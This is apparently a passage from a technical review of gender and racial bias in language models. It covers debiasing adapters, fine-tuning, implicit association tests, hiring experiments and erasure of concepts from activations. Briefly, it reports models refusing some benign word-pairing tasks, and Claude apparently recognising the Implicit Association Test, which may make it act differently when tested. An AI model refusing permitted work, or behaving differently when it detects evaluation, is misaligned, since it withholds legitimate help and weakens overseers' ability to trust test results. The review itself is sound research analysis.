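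This experiment did not change the models' weights, so it shows that bias carries over from one use of a model to another. Unlike the studies from 2020 and 2022, it didn't test what happens when a model goes through more training. The researchers also say they found a correlation and make no claim about its cause.

### What a correlation near 1 leaves out

A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most and least biased. It does not measure how much bias is left, as an example with three invented occupations shows. Positive numbers mean that a model picks the occupation more often for men, and negative numbers mean that it picks the occupation more often for women.

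| Occupation | Before | Every bias halved | Every bias moved 20 points towards women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | +60 | +30 | +40 |
| Doctor | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| Nurse | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| Average size | 40 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Correlation with "before" | | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. If every y is half of x, the top and bottom of the fraction are both half of Σ(x − x̄)², here about 2,533, so r is 1. Dividing every bias by a hundred would give the same result, although hardly any bias would remain. Adding the same number to every bias doesn't change r either, because the formula subtracts the averages.

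Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern. Its average selection bias was 22.0 points when the researchers used its word probabilities and 9.9 when they asked it multiple-choice questions, yet the correlation was still at least 0.94.

The content of the worked examples also mattered more than the correlation suggests. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 30.6 points with 100 examples that followed stereotypes and 20.6 points with 100 that contradicted them. The correlations with its original biases were 0.97 and 0.92, but a user would probably care more about the ten-point difference in average bias.

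### From the base model to the instruction-tuned one

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested transfer between stages of training directly, by comparing two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning reduced average bias by about a sixth in Mistral (from 40.9 to 34.1 points) and a twentieth in Falcon (from 30.9 to 29.5). It left the pattern of bias almost intact, with correlations between the base and tuned versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

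Falcon's small improvement may reflect better reading comprehension rather than greater fairness. Its bias decreased only on sentences with a right answer, where the instruction-tuned model was also more accurate. On the ambiguous sentences, its bias rose slightly, from 38.0 to 39.7 points.

The broadest evidence on timing comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. Overall scores then stayed fairly level through the later stages, including instruction tuning.

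They also checked whether the base and instruction-tuned versions of three families of small models use the same internal signals. One pair of sentences describes Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people. They added noise to the model's input for "Italy", which disrupted its preference between the two sentences. Then they restored one internal activation at a time from an undisturbed run and measured how much of the preference came back.

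Activations copied from the base model into the instruction-tuned model worked about as well as the instruction-tuned model's own, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the two versions share much of the mechanism behind these preferences. The preferences did change somewhat in strength. For stereotypes about professions, they became 14 per cent stronger in OLMo 2 and 9 per cent weaker in Llama 3.2.

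Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they studied ordinary instruction tuning and did not test any debiased models. Training that targets these sentence pairs, such as BiasUnlearn, can bring the scores close to 50, though other training may not change them.

Post-training can also change behaviour in ways that such scores miss. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about people, given only their occupation and education. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. The training examples for the first stage had only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change. If the shift was similar in every occupation, as in the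 last column of the invented table, a correlation would not detect it.

### Moving a debiasing adapter to another model

Liu and colleagues tested whether debiasing trained on one version of a model works on another. They trained BiasUnlearn adapters, which make stereotyped sentences less likely and anti-stereotyped ones more likely, on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then added these adapters to the instruction-tuned versions without further training. The table gives the stereotype scores on StereoSet, where 50 is ideal.

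| Instruction-tuned model | No adapter | Adapter from the base model | Adapter trained on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.23 | 53.61 | 49.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.04 | 50.75 | 48.42 |

The adapters from the base models had most of the effect of adapters trained specifically for these models. They also did little damage to language modelling. Llama's score fell by 1.2 points, and Mistral's hardly changed.

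The BiasUnlearn team infer that pre-training embeds bias deep inside a model, where ordinary fine-tuning can't change it. They also think their method has separated the parameters responsible for bias from the rest.

There is a simpler explanation. If instruction tuning changes a weight matrix from W₀ to W₀ + Δ, adding the adapter gives

h = (W₀ + Δ)x + BAx

The adapter's contribution, BAx, doesn't depend directly on Δ. As long as the inputs x are similar in the two models, the adapter shifts both towards anti-stereotyped sentences by about the same amount. This would happen whether or not the adapter acted on the source of the bias.

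The scores fit this explanation well. The base versions started with scores close to those of their instruction-tuned counterparts, and the adapter lowered Llama's score by 16.0 points in the base version and 15.3 in the instruction-tuned one. It lowered Mistral's by 15.3 and 11.6 points, respectively.

A better test would add the adapter to an unbiased version of the model. The score should stay near 50 if the adapter only removes an existing association, but drop well below 50 if it adds a fixed preference. The published test can't distinguish the two because every model in it started with about the same bias.

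The activation experiments of Yahia and colleagues make the team's explanation more plausible, since they suggest that base and instruction-tuned models do share representations of bias. But an adapter can use a shared representation without removing it. The claim that ordinary fine-tuning can't alter the bias is too strong, because the only evidence for it here comes from two models, each fine-tuned in one particular way.

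Developers may be able to train one adapter and use it on several versions of a model. The BiasUnlearn paper goes further and predicts that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased. The transfer test doesn't support this prediction, because it applied the correction after instruction tuning and so didn't show whether a correction made to the base model survives later training.

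### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a debiased model

Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned debiased and original models for 5,500 steps and measured bias every 500 steps. Bias increased on all three tasks in both sets of models. They conclude that the debiased models relearned the bias that had been removed, which they attribute to the training data. The training data for one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contained 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones.

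Part of the increase in bias may come from the classifier getting better at its task. A classifier that has barely learned the task gives poor answers for every group, so it has little room to treat groups differently. As it improves, gaps can appear even if the model has not lost any fairness. Comparing debiased and original models at the same step is therefore more informative than looking at the increase alone. This comparison is also discouraging, because some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in fine-tuning.

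The effect also depends on how much biased text the model is fine-tuned on. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a debiased BERT on data sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, varying the share of sentences with female words from none to all. The model's stereotype score rose to around 55 at most, while a model without debiasing could end up about as biased as the original BERT. With less training data, the debiased model's score stayed closer to its starting value.

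On this evidence, debiasing gave BERT a lasting advantage, though fine-tuning reduced it. The researchers describe the debiased model's score as an approximate lower limit for any model fine-tuned from it, if the new data contain some bias.

However, a low score may again reflect general forgetting, as in the earlier tests with unchanged text. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) reports that further training on text with no gender words brought the StereoSet score to 50, and that even training on stereotyped text lowered it. The text without gender words also made the models forget more than debiasing text did. So if a debiased model still scores near 50 after a developer fine-tunes it on legal contracts, the debiasing may have survived, or the fine-tuning may have weakened the model's preferences in general.

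A bias that appears after fine-tuning may also be newly learned. In the occupation task, a RoBERTa model that Steed and colleagues trained from random weights learned nearly the whole pattern from the biographies alone. So if a debiased model became biased on this task, we could conclude little about whether the earlier debiasing had only hidden the inherited bias.

### Freezing the correction

If fine-tuning overwrites a correction, an obvious remedy is to freeze the correction. In *PEFTDebias* (2023), Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal trained a small set of debiasing parameters on text with words for social groups swapped, then froze them while the rest of BERT learned a task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually freezes the original model and trains only the small set of parameters.

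They compared four kinds of addition on two tasks. For identifying occupations, the table shows the gap in the model's accuracy between women and men. For detecting hate speech, it shows how much more often the model wrongly flagged sentences that mentioned racial groups. The last column uses a separate set of sentences built from templates. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Occupation gap | Hate speech, same data set | Hate speech, template sentences |
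|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.05 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Debiasing all weights first | 12.86 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Frozen adapter layers | 13.22 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Frozen LoRA | 13.67 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Frozen prompt vectors | 11.98 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Frozen sparse update | 12.04 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The improvement depends on the method and the test, though Agarwal and colleagues describe it as significant. LoRA made the occupation gap slightly worse than doing nothing. It improved results on hate speech from the same data set but worsened them on the template sentences. Prompt tuning was the only method that did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all three tests, and it reduced the occupation gap by only about a point.

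LoRA may have done poorly partly because there was little debiasing to preserve. Before BERT learned the occupation task, LoRA had lowered BERT's StereoSet score for gender only from 60.0 to 58.9, while prompt tuning had lowered it to 56.6.

Freezing the update also doesn't preserve its effect if the original weights can still change. Suppose again that a weight of 3 carries a signal from "nurse" towards "she", and that a debiasing update of −3 cancels it. Training on biased text might then raise the original weight from 3 to 5 while the update stays frozen at −3. The combined weight would be 2, and the stereotype would be back.

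Freezing everything except the final classifier would prevent this, but when Jin and colleagues tried it, bias fell in one of their three experiments and rose in the other two. It also made the models worse at their tasks. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the task and so relies on crude cues, such as the mere mention of a group.

### Gaps in the evidence on current models

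These tests of whether debiasing survives all used BERT or closely related models, mostly on classification tasks. Tests on large generative models appear to be rare. The most important experiment for LoRA would be to debias a current model, fine-tune it on an ordinary task such as summarising discharge notes, then measure its bias again and compare it with that of a model that never had the bias. Without such results, we can only extrapolate about whether debiased models will stay unbiased after fine-tuning or quickly become biased again.

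Merging raises a similar problem. Developers sometimes average the weights of several versions of a model to combine their skills. If they average a debiased version with an uncorrected one, the update of −3 becomes −1.5, and half of the original signal returns. A developer would have to test whether real models behave like this simple sum.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, could also weaken a correction. If the stored values are multiples of 0.5, a weight of 3.0 and a corrected weight of 2.9 both become 3.0, and the change is lost. Real quantisation methods round less crudely than this. The risk is greatest when a correction consists of many tiny changes merged into the original weights.

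*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantised models tended to give more stereotyped answers on WinoBias and on BBQ's ambiguous questions, but measures based on word probabilities showed smaller gaps between groups. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to a general drop in the probabilities the models assigned to text rather than to a reduction in bias. A developer who checked a quantised model only with a probability-based score could conclude that it had become fairer when its answers had become more stereotyped.

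## Do models that pass direct tests still show bias in indirect tests and realistic decisions?

Many do, but most of the evidence comes from models that went through general safety training, not models debiased with LoRA. Safety training here means the part of instruction tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid discriminatory answers. It usually reduces explicit bias, which a model shows when asked directly about groups. It seems to have much less effect on implicit bias, which appears only in indirect tasks, such as pairing words.

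These results bear on LoRA debiasing because both safety training and LoRA debiasing usually judge a model only by its answers to a sample of prompts. If safety training can leave a bias in place on prompts its sample didn't cover, an adapter trained on a few thousand sentences could too. But we can't infer from these results how often adapters fail, because a model trained to decline racist requests hasn't been trained to pair words neutrally, whereas an adapter trained on word pairs might do well on them. The closest direct evidence on LoRA is still Bouchouchi and colleagues' finding that debiasing improved their models' reading texts but not their bedtime stories.

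### The word-association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not report when asked. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round "men" and "career" share a key, and in another "women" and "career" do. People tend to respond faster when the pairing fits a stereotype, and the score is based on the difference in speed.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, replaced reaction times with choices. Their prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two group words after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after seven humanities subjects and seven scientific ones. It gave five of the humanities to "girl" and five of the sciences to "boy". The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts one:

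5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1, one that always reversed it would score −1, and random answers would average zero.

The team tested 21 stereotypes on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on established benchmarks. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, for example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it wrote "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one.

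Across the models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 topics, though on sexual orientation it favoured gay people. The words "black" and "white" produced the strongest effects, African and Arab names produced weaker ones, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

Larger models tended to score higher. The researchers suggest that safety training may have erased some associations from small models but not from larger ones. Small models may also just follow the instructions less consistently, which would pull their scores towards zero.

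BBQ lets a model answer that it can't tell, but the association test doesn't, and no model refused to take it. A high score therefore shows which associations a model favors when it has to choose, but not that it would bring them up unprompted.

### From word pairs to decisions

The same team tested whether these associations affect decisions by having models invent short profiles of two people and then assign each person to one of two roles. In one scenario, Julia and Ben are a married couple leading one workshop on weddings and one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and those with white names for higher-status ones. The biases were weaker than in the word test, and the models refused about a fifth of these requests.

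GPT-4 then did both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If it made the discriminatory choice half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 73 per cent of the time at a score of 1.

The study's design may have produced part of that link. GPT-4's own word pairs were in its context when it made each decision, and the decisions used the same themes as the pairs, so it may only have been keeping its answers consistent within one conversation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the tasks limits how far the result applies to real decisions.

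GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time. It endorsed science for female students 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. Employers often have to compare applicants, however, so the forced comparison resembles some real decisions.

### An earlier result on dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for racial bias without naming any group. They paired tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English. In one pair, the original began "I be so happy" and the translation began "I am so happy". They measured how strongly models associated the writer of each version with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They tested 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 up to GPT-4, all of which are now old.

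In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in the standard dialect. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for the standard dialect. No real court would decide a case on such evidence, so these figures show the direction of the prejudice more than the size of any likely harm.

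The team also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives the models chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans named as a group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of the dialect, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

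Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback data sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A debiasing data set that covers only group names and pronouns could easily have the same gap. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the models may differ in other ways.

### Llama 3 before and after safety training

Sun and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison because Meta publishes both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. They wrote 9,232 prompts about race, with direct and indirect versions closely matched in wording and length. An indirect prompt might ask the model to assign "black" and "white" to "walkman" and "grenade", using each word once. The direct version asks the model how much it agrees that black is more related to grenade and white to walkman.

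In Llama 3 70B, instruction tuning cut explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.13 per cent, where zero is ideal. But it raised implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where 50 per cent is the chance level.

Increased prejudice may not explain the whole rise. The models always gave their most likely answer, so a slight preference for pairing "black" with "grenade" counted as much as an overwhelming one. The base version also follows instructions less reliably, and if its answers sometimes didn't depend on the meaning of the words, that alone would have brought its score closer to 50 per cent.

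The instruction-tuned model behaved as if "black" and "white" were colours unless the prompt made race clear. When the prompts told it to treat the words purely as colours, its implicit bias was 93.6 per cent, close to the original 91.4. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was only 38.5 per cent, meaning the model linked the Black names with the negative words less often than chance.

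To check this, the researchers looked inside the smaller 8B version using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the association prompts. Then they ran a new prompt asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones. Their score is

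(change in the probability of "color") − (change in the probability of "race")

averaged over the layers that supplied the activations. A positive score means that the model represents the word more as a colour.

| Activations taken from | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in association prompts | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
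| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The instruction-tuned model represented the ambiguous words almost exactly as it represented colours. The base model leaned very slightly towards race in all three cases.

This fits the explanation that the model's safeguards against racism don't engage when it reads the two words as colours. In a further test, Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for those words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

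This is good evidence that how the model interprets the words matters, but a score of 71.2 per cent is still far above chance, so interpretation can't be the whole explanation. The experiment changed the representation of race but did not identify any safeguard, so the safeguard part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Debiasing by awareness

The team's LoRA experiment applied the same idea to the weights of the 8B model. GPT-4o wrote the 431 training examples. One example paired a question about whether white and black are given the same consideration in the workplace with a reply describing how policies affect Black and white employees differently. The adapters had a rank of 4 and changed only two of the attention matrices in each layer they covered.

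Training only layers 1 to 20 lowered implicit bias to about 42 per cent. Training layers 21 to 32 lowered it to 58.7 per cent, while training all the layers gave less stable results. The adapters also reduced explicit bias and biased answers to BBQ's questions about Black and white people, at some cost in following instructions:

| Layers trained | Explicit bias | Biased BBQ answers | Failed to give a clear answer |
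|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 to 20 | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21 to 32 | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

In the failed cases, the model made a positive remark about the topic without choosing an answer, even when the question contained enough information to answer it. If these replies counted as unbiased, they could account for all of the 5.8-point improvement on BBQ from training the later layers, but a much smaller share of the 20-point improvement from training the early layers.

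The early-layer result shows that a very small update can change behaviour on an indirect test, even with prompts that were not in the training data. This makes it hard to argue that low-rank debiasing must be superficial. But the researchers compared the adapters only with the untrained model, so some of the change may have come from fine-tuning in general rather than from debiasing. The activation experiment involved no training, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to explain all of the change.

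The training made the model more sensitive to race but did not teach it to stop linking "black" with weapons. Sun and colleagues say the model recognises the bias and then suppresses it. On this account, the association may still be there, and a prompt that the model does not interpret as being about race could bring it out again.

### Are colour words a fair test of racial bias?

A sceptic could use the same findings to dismiss the main result. English has many expressions in which black is bad and white is good, such as "a black mark" or "a white lie". If the model processes "black" as a colour when it pairs the word with "guilty", the pairing may reflect this convention rather than bias against Black people.

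Sun and colleagues reply that they judge bias from the point of view of the person reading the answer. They count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, even if the speaker claims to have meant no harm. They add that people who play down race in their decisions also show subtle biases.

This is a reasonable defence of calling the answers a harmful portrayal. A Black reader who sees "black" next to "criminal", "rifle" and "horrible" has good reason to object, whatever the model's activations represent. But this defence is much weaker as evidence about how the model would treat a Black applicant or defendant. The results with names are more relevant to that question, and in those the larger model leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

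The objection can't explain some of the other evidence, such as why GPT-4 assigned science to boys, or why models judged speakers of African American English more harshly even when the prompt mentioned no colour.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might let them detect a stereotype. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association test on 15 stereotypes with and without this step. Scores again run from −1 to 1.

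| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so they prompted it to think step by step, but this made no difference.

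They also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but often appears next to bad things. Reasoning did not reduce these associations similarly. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general, and its effect on stereotypes may depend on safety training that takes effect once the model detects a sensitive topic.

The differences between topics are relevant to the dispute over colour words. Reasoning had the least effect on associations with skin-tone words such as "dark" and "light", and the most on those linking race with guilt. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, whereas "Black" and "White" have few plausible non-racial readings next to words about guilt. This fits the idea that a model corrects a bias only when it identifies the bias as social.

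Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much a model reasoned instead of what it answered. This makes their test closer to the human version, which measures reaction times. They gave the model a rule, such as linking men with career and women with family, and asked it to sort a name like Steve. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. Because the prompt determined the right answer in both conditions, they could compare how many tokens the model used to reach it.

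They ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53 per cent more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two open models mostly showed the same pattern, though DeepSeek-R1's effects were smaller. But on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype.

A model might reason for longer because it is checking an unusual instruction, so longer reasoning is not discrimination in itself. All five models also used more tokens when they had to link flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the measure seems to pick up any unfamiliar pairing. Lee and Lai examined the written reasoning of the models that made it available and found that its content did not readily explain the differences.

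The refusals are more worrying, since a user would see them. Nearly all came in the tests that linked European American and African American names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85 per cent were in the condition that reversed the stereotype, so it refused more often to link African American names with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. By contrast, 84 per cent of Claude's refusals were in the stereotyped condition.

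When Claude did not refuse, it also mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials in about 16 per cent of its answers. A model that recognises a test may respond differently from how it does in ordinary use, so its results on that test are a weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on a more practical task, deciding whether to interview job applicants. They used real CVs from information technology and changed only the names, which signalled race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

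These instructions worked in a simple version of the task, where interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

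Asking these three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. That test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. An employer who tested only one of these prompts could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. None of the model's explanations for these decisions mentioned race or sex.

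Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that diversity statements on Meta's careers page were responsible, but removing them made little difference. The bias is unfair and shows that passing a simple test doesn't guarantee fair decisions. However, it is poor evidence that inherited stereotypes remained after safety training, because traditional stereotypes would favour white and male applicants. Safety training may even have caused the bias, although the study did not compare the models with their base versions.

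As an alternative to prompting, the researchers edited the activations of four open models while they were running. They first took a separate set of artificial examples and found the average activations for each group. The difference between two group averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u for race and another for sex. For each direction, they calculated the midpoint b between the two groups and changed every activation v to

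v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and the two groups average 3 and −1 along it, so b is 1. The activations (4, 7) and (−2, 7) both become (1, 7). The part that distinguished the groups is now the same for both, and the rest is unchanged. The researchers did this for every token at every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the CVs gave no names but mentioned membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions. The directions came from examples with explicit signs of race, so they seem to capture something more general than first names.

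Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the direction entirely, by setting the component along u to zero instead of to the midpoint, worked for Mistral Small and Gemma 2 27B but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

Internal editing was therefore much more reliable than prompting in these tests, but it requires access to the model's weights. The study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and its prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop group membership from affecting decisions, not to erase every association, so the edited models may still link nurses with women.

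Their method seems to conflict with the Llama experiment, in which making race more prominent reduced bias, but a difference between the two tasks may explain this. The hiring models used the applicant's race in a decision where it was irrelevant, so neutralising it helped. Llama apparently did not detect the racial meaning of an ambiguous word, so neutralising race there would not have triggered its safeguards. A developer needs to know which problem a model has before deciding whether to make a group's identity more prominent or neutralise it.

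## Does biased information remain inside a model whose answers look fair?

Information about gender and race usually remains inside the model, even after LoRA debiasing. It is harder to establish that this information still acts as a bias, because legitimate tasks require much of it and many tests of a model's internals detect information without showing whether the model uses it.

### Reading activations and changing them

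A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as gender, from the numbers in a model's activations. Most are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for "My friend is a nurse" and (−2, 1) for "My friend is an electrician". A probe with weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold of zero would label the nurse female and the electrician male.

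An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction. If the direction is (1, 0), the activations for both sentences become (0, 1), and a model that was relying on this difference should now treat the nurse and the electrician alike. Steering instead adds a vector to the activation. For example, the researcher can add (4, 0) to change the electrician sentence's activation to (2, 1), then check whether the model now writes "she".

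If ablating biased information changes a model's answers, that suggests the model normally uses the information to answer. Changing the answers by steering is weaker evidence, because the added vector may be much larger than any difference that occurs in normal use.

### Word vectors that could still be sorted by gender

The worry that debiasing hides information is older than today's models. Earlier language systems gave each word a single fixed vector, and researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed in the direction from "she" to "he". One debiasing method subtracted the part of the vector along this direction from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another trained new vectors that concentrated gender information in one number, which a developer could then drop.

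In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before debiasing and used an algorithm to divide their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5 per cent of the time for the first debiasing method and 85.6 per cent for the second. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased vectors and tested on 4,000 others correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9 per cent for the first method and 96.5 per cent for the second.

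This happens because subtracting one component leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The algorithm may have sorted the words by topic. The female list included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male list included "teammates" and "training camp", so a classifier could separate many of them without any notion of gender. But Gonen and Goldberg were worried about this kind of cue, because a program that screens CVs could learn from such words to prefer men without ever using "he" or "she". They showed that the debiased vectors still made such discrimination possible, but did not test whether any system actually discriminated.

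### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

If removing one direction isn't enough, a developer can remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats both steps on what is left until linear classifiers can no longer predict gender.

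After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Removing ten directions that INLP found cut the accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten that people chose, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", cut it only to 80.7 per cent. People evidently overlook many of the ways word vectors encode gender.

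INLP also reduced bias when Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT's activations to identify people's occupations from their biographies. Erasing gender from the activations reduced the typical gap between how often men and women were classified correctly from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points. It also lowered overall accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

After gender had been erased from a set of word vectors, a small neural network could still recover it with 85 per cent accuracy, because the network could combine the numbers in non-linear ways. A different non-linear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors. One classifier's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is gone, because another kind of classifier may find it.

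*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with an exact formula. The formula relies on a proof that linear probes can't recover any information about group membership if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so groups with equal average activations get equal average scores. Because the usual training losses are convex, replacing a group's varied scores with their average can't increase the loss, so no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same score.

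The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that separate the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, only one such direction has to be removed. If the activations already vary equally in every direction and the groups are the same size, this edit is the one Karvonen and Marks used to close the gaps in hiring.

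Even when the guarantee holds, a nonlinear rule can still recover gender. Suppose one of the numbers in an activation is always 0 for men, while for women it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing, but a rule that classifies every nonzero value as a woman is always right.

Even a linear score can still separate the groups in this example. If an employer ranked applicants by that score, a randomly chosen woman would rank below a randomly chosen man three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative about rank when the groups' averages are equal.

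Women and men can also have equal averages overall but different averages within an occupation. If female nurses score −1 and male nurses 1, and the pattern is reversed for electricians, the overall averages for women and men can be the same. A probe restricted to nurses would still identify their sex perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues dealt with this by training each round's classifier on people from a single occupation.

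*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to decide what to erase, so it removes some of the information that linear methods miss. *LEACE* suggests that this missed information matters less inside large models, because researchers have found that networks tend to encode concepts along straight directions. Linear erasure at every layer may therefore be enough in practice, but this conclusion rests on how models usually work and is not part of the proof.

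### Information that a probe finds but the model may not need

Removing the information a probe uses can also leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained probes on the activations of two small models to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones. The probes were right 73 per cent of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Disabling the most important neurons, about 5 per cent of the total, reduced both probes to chance accuracy.

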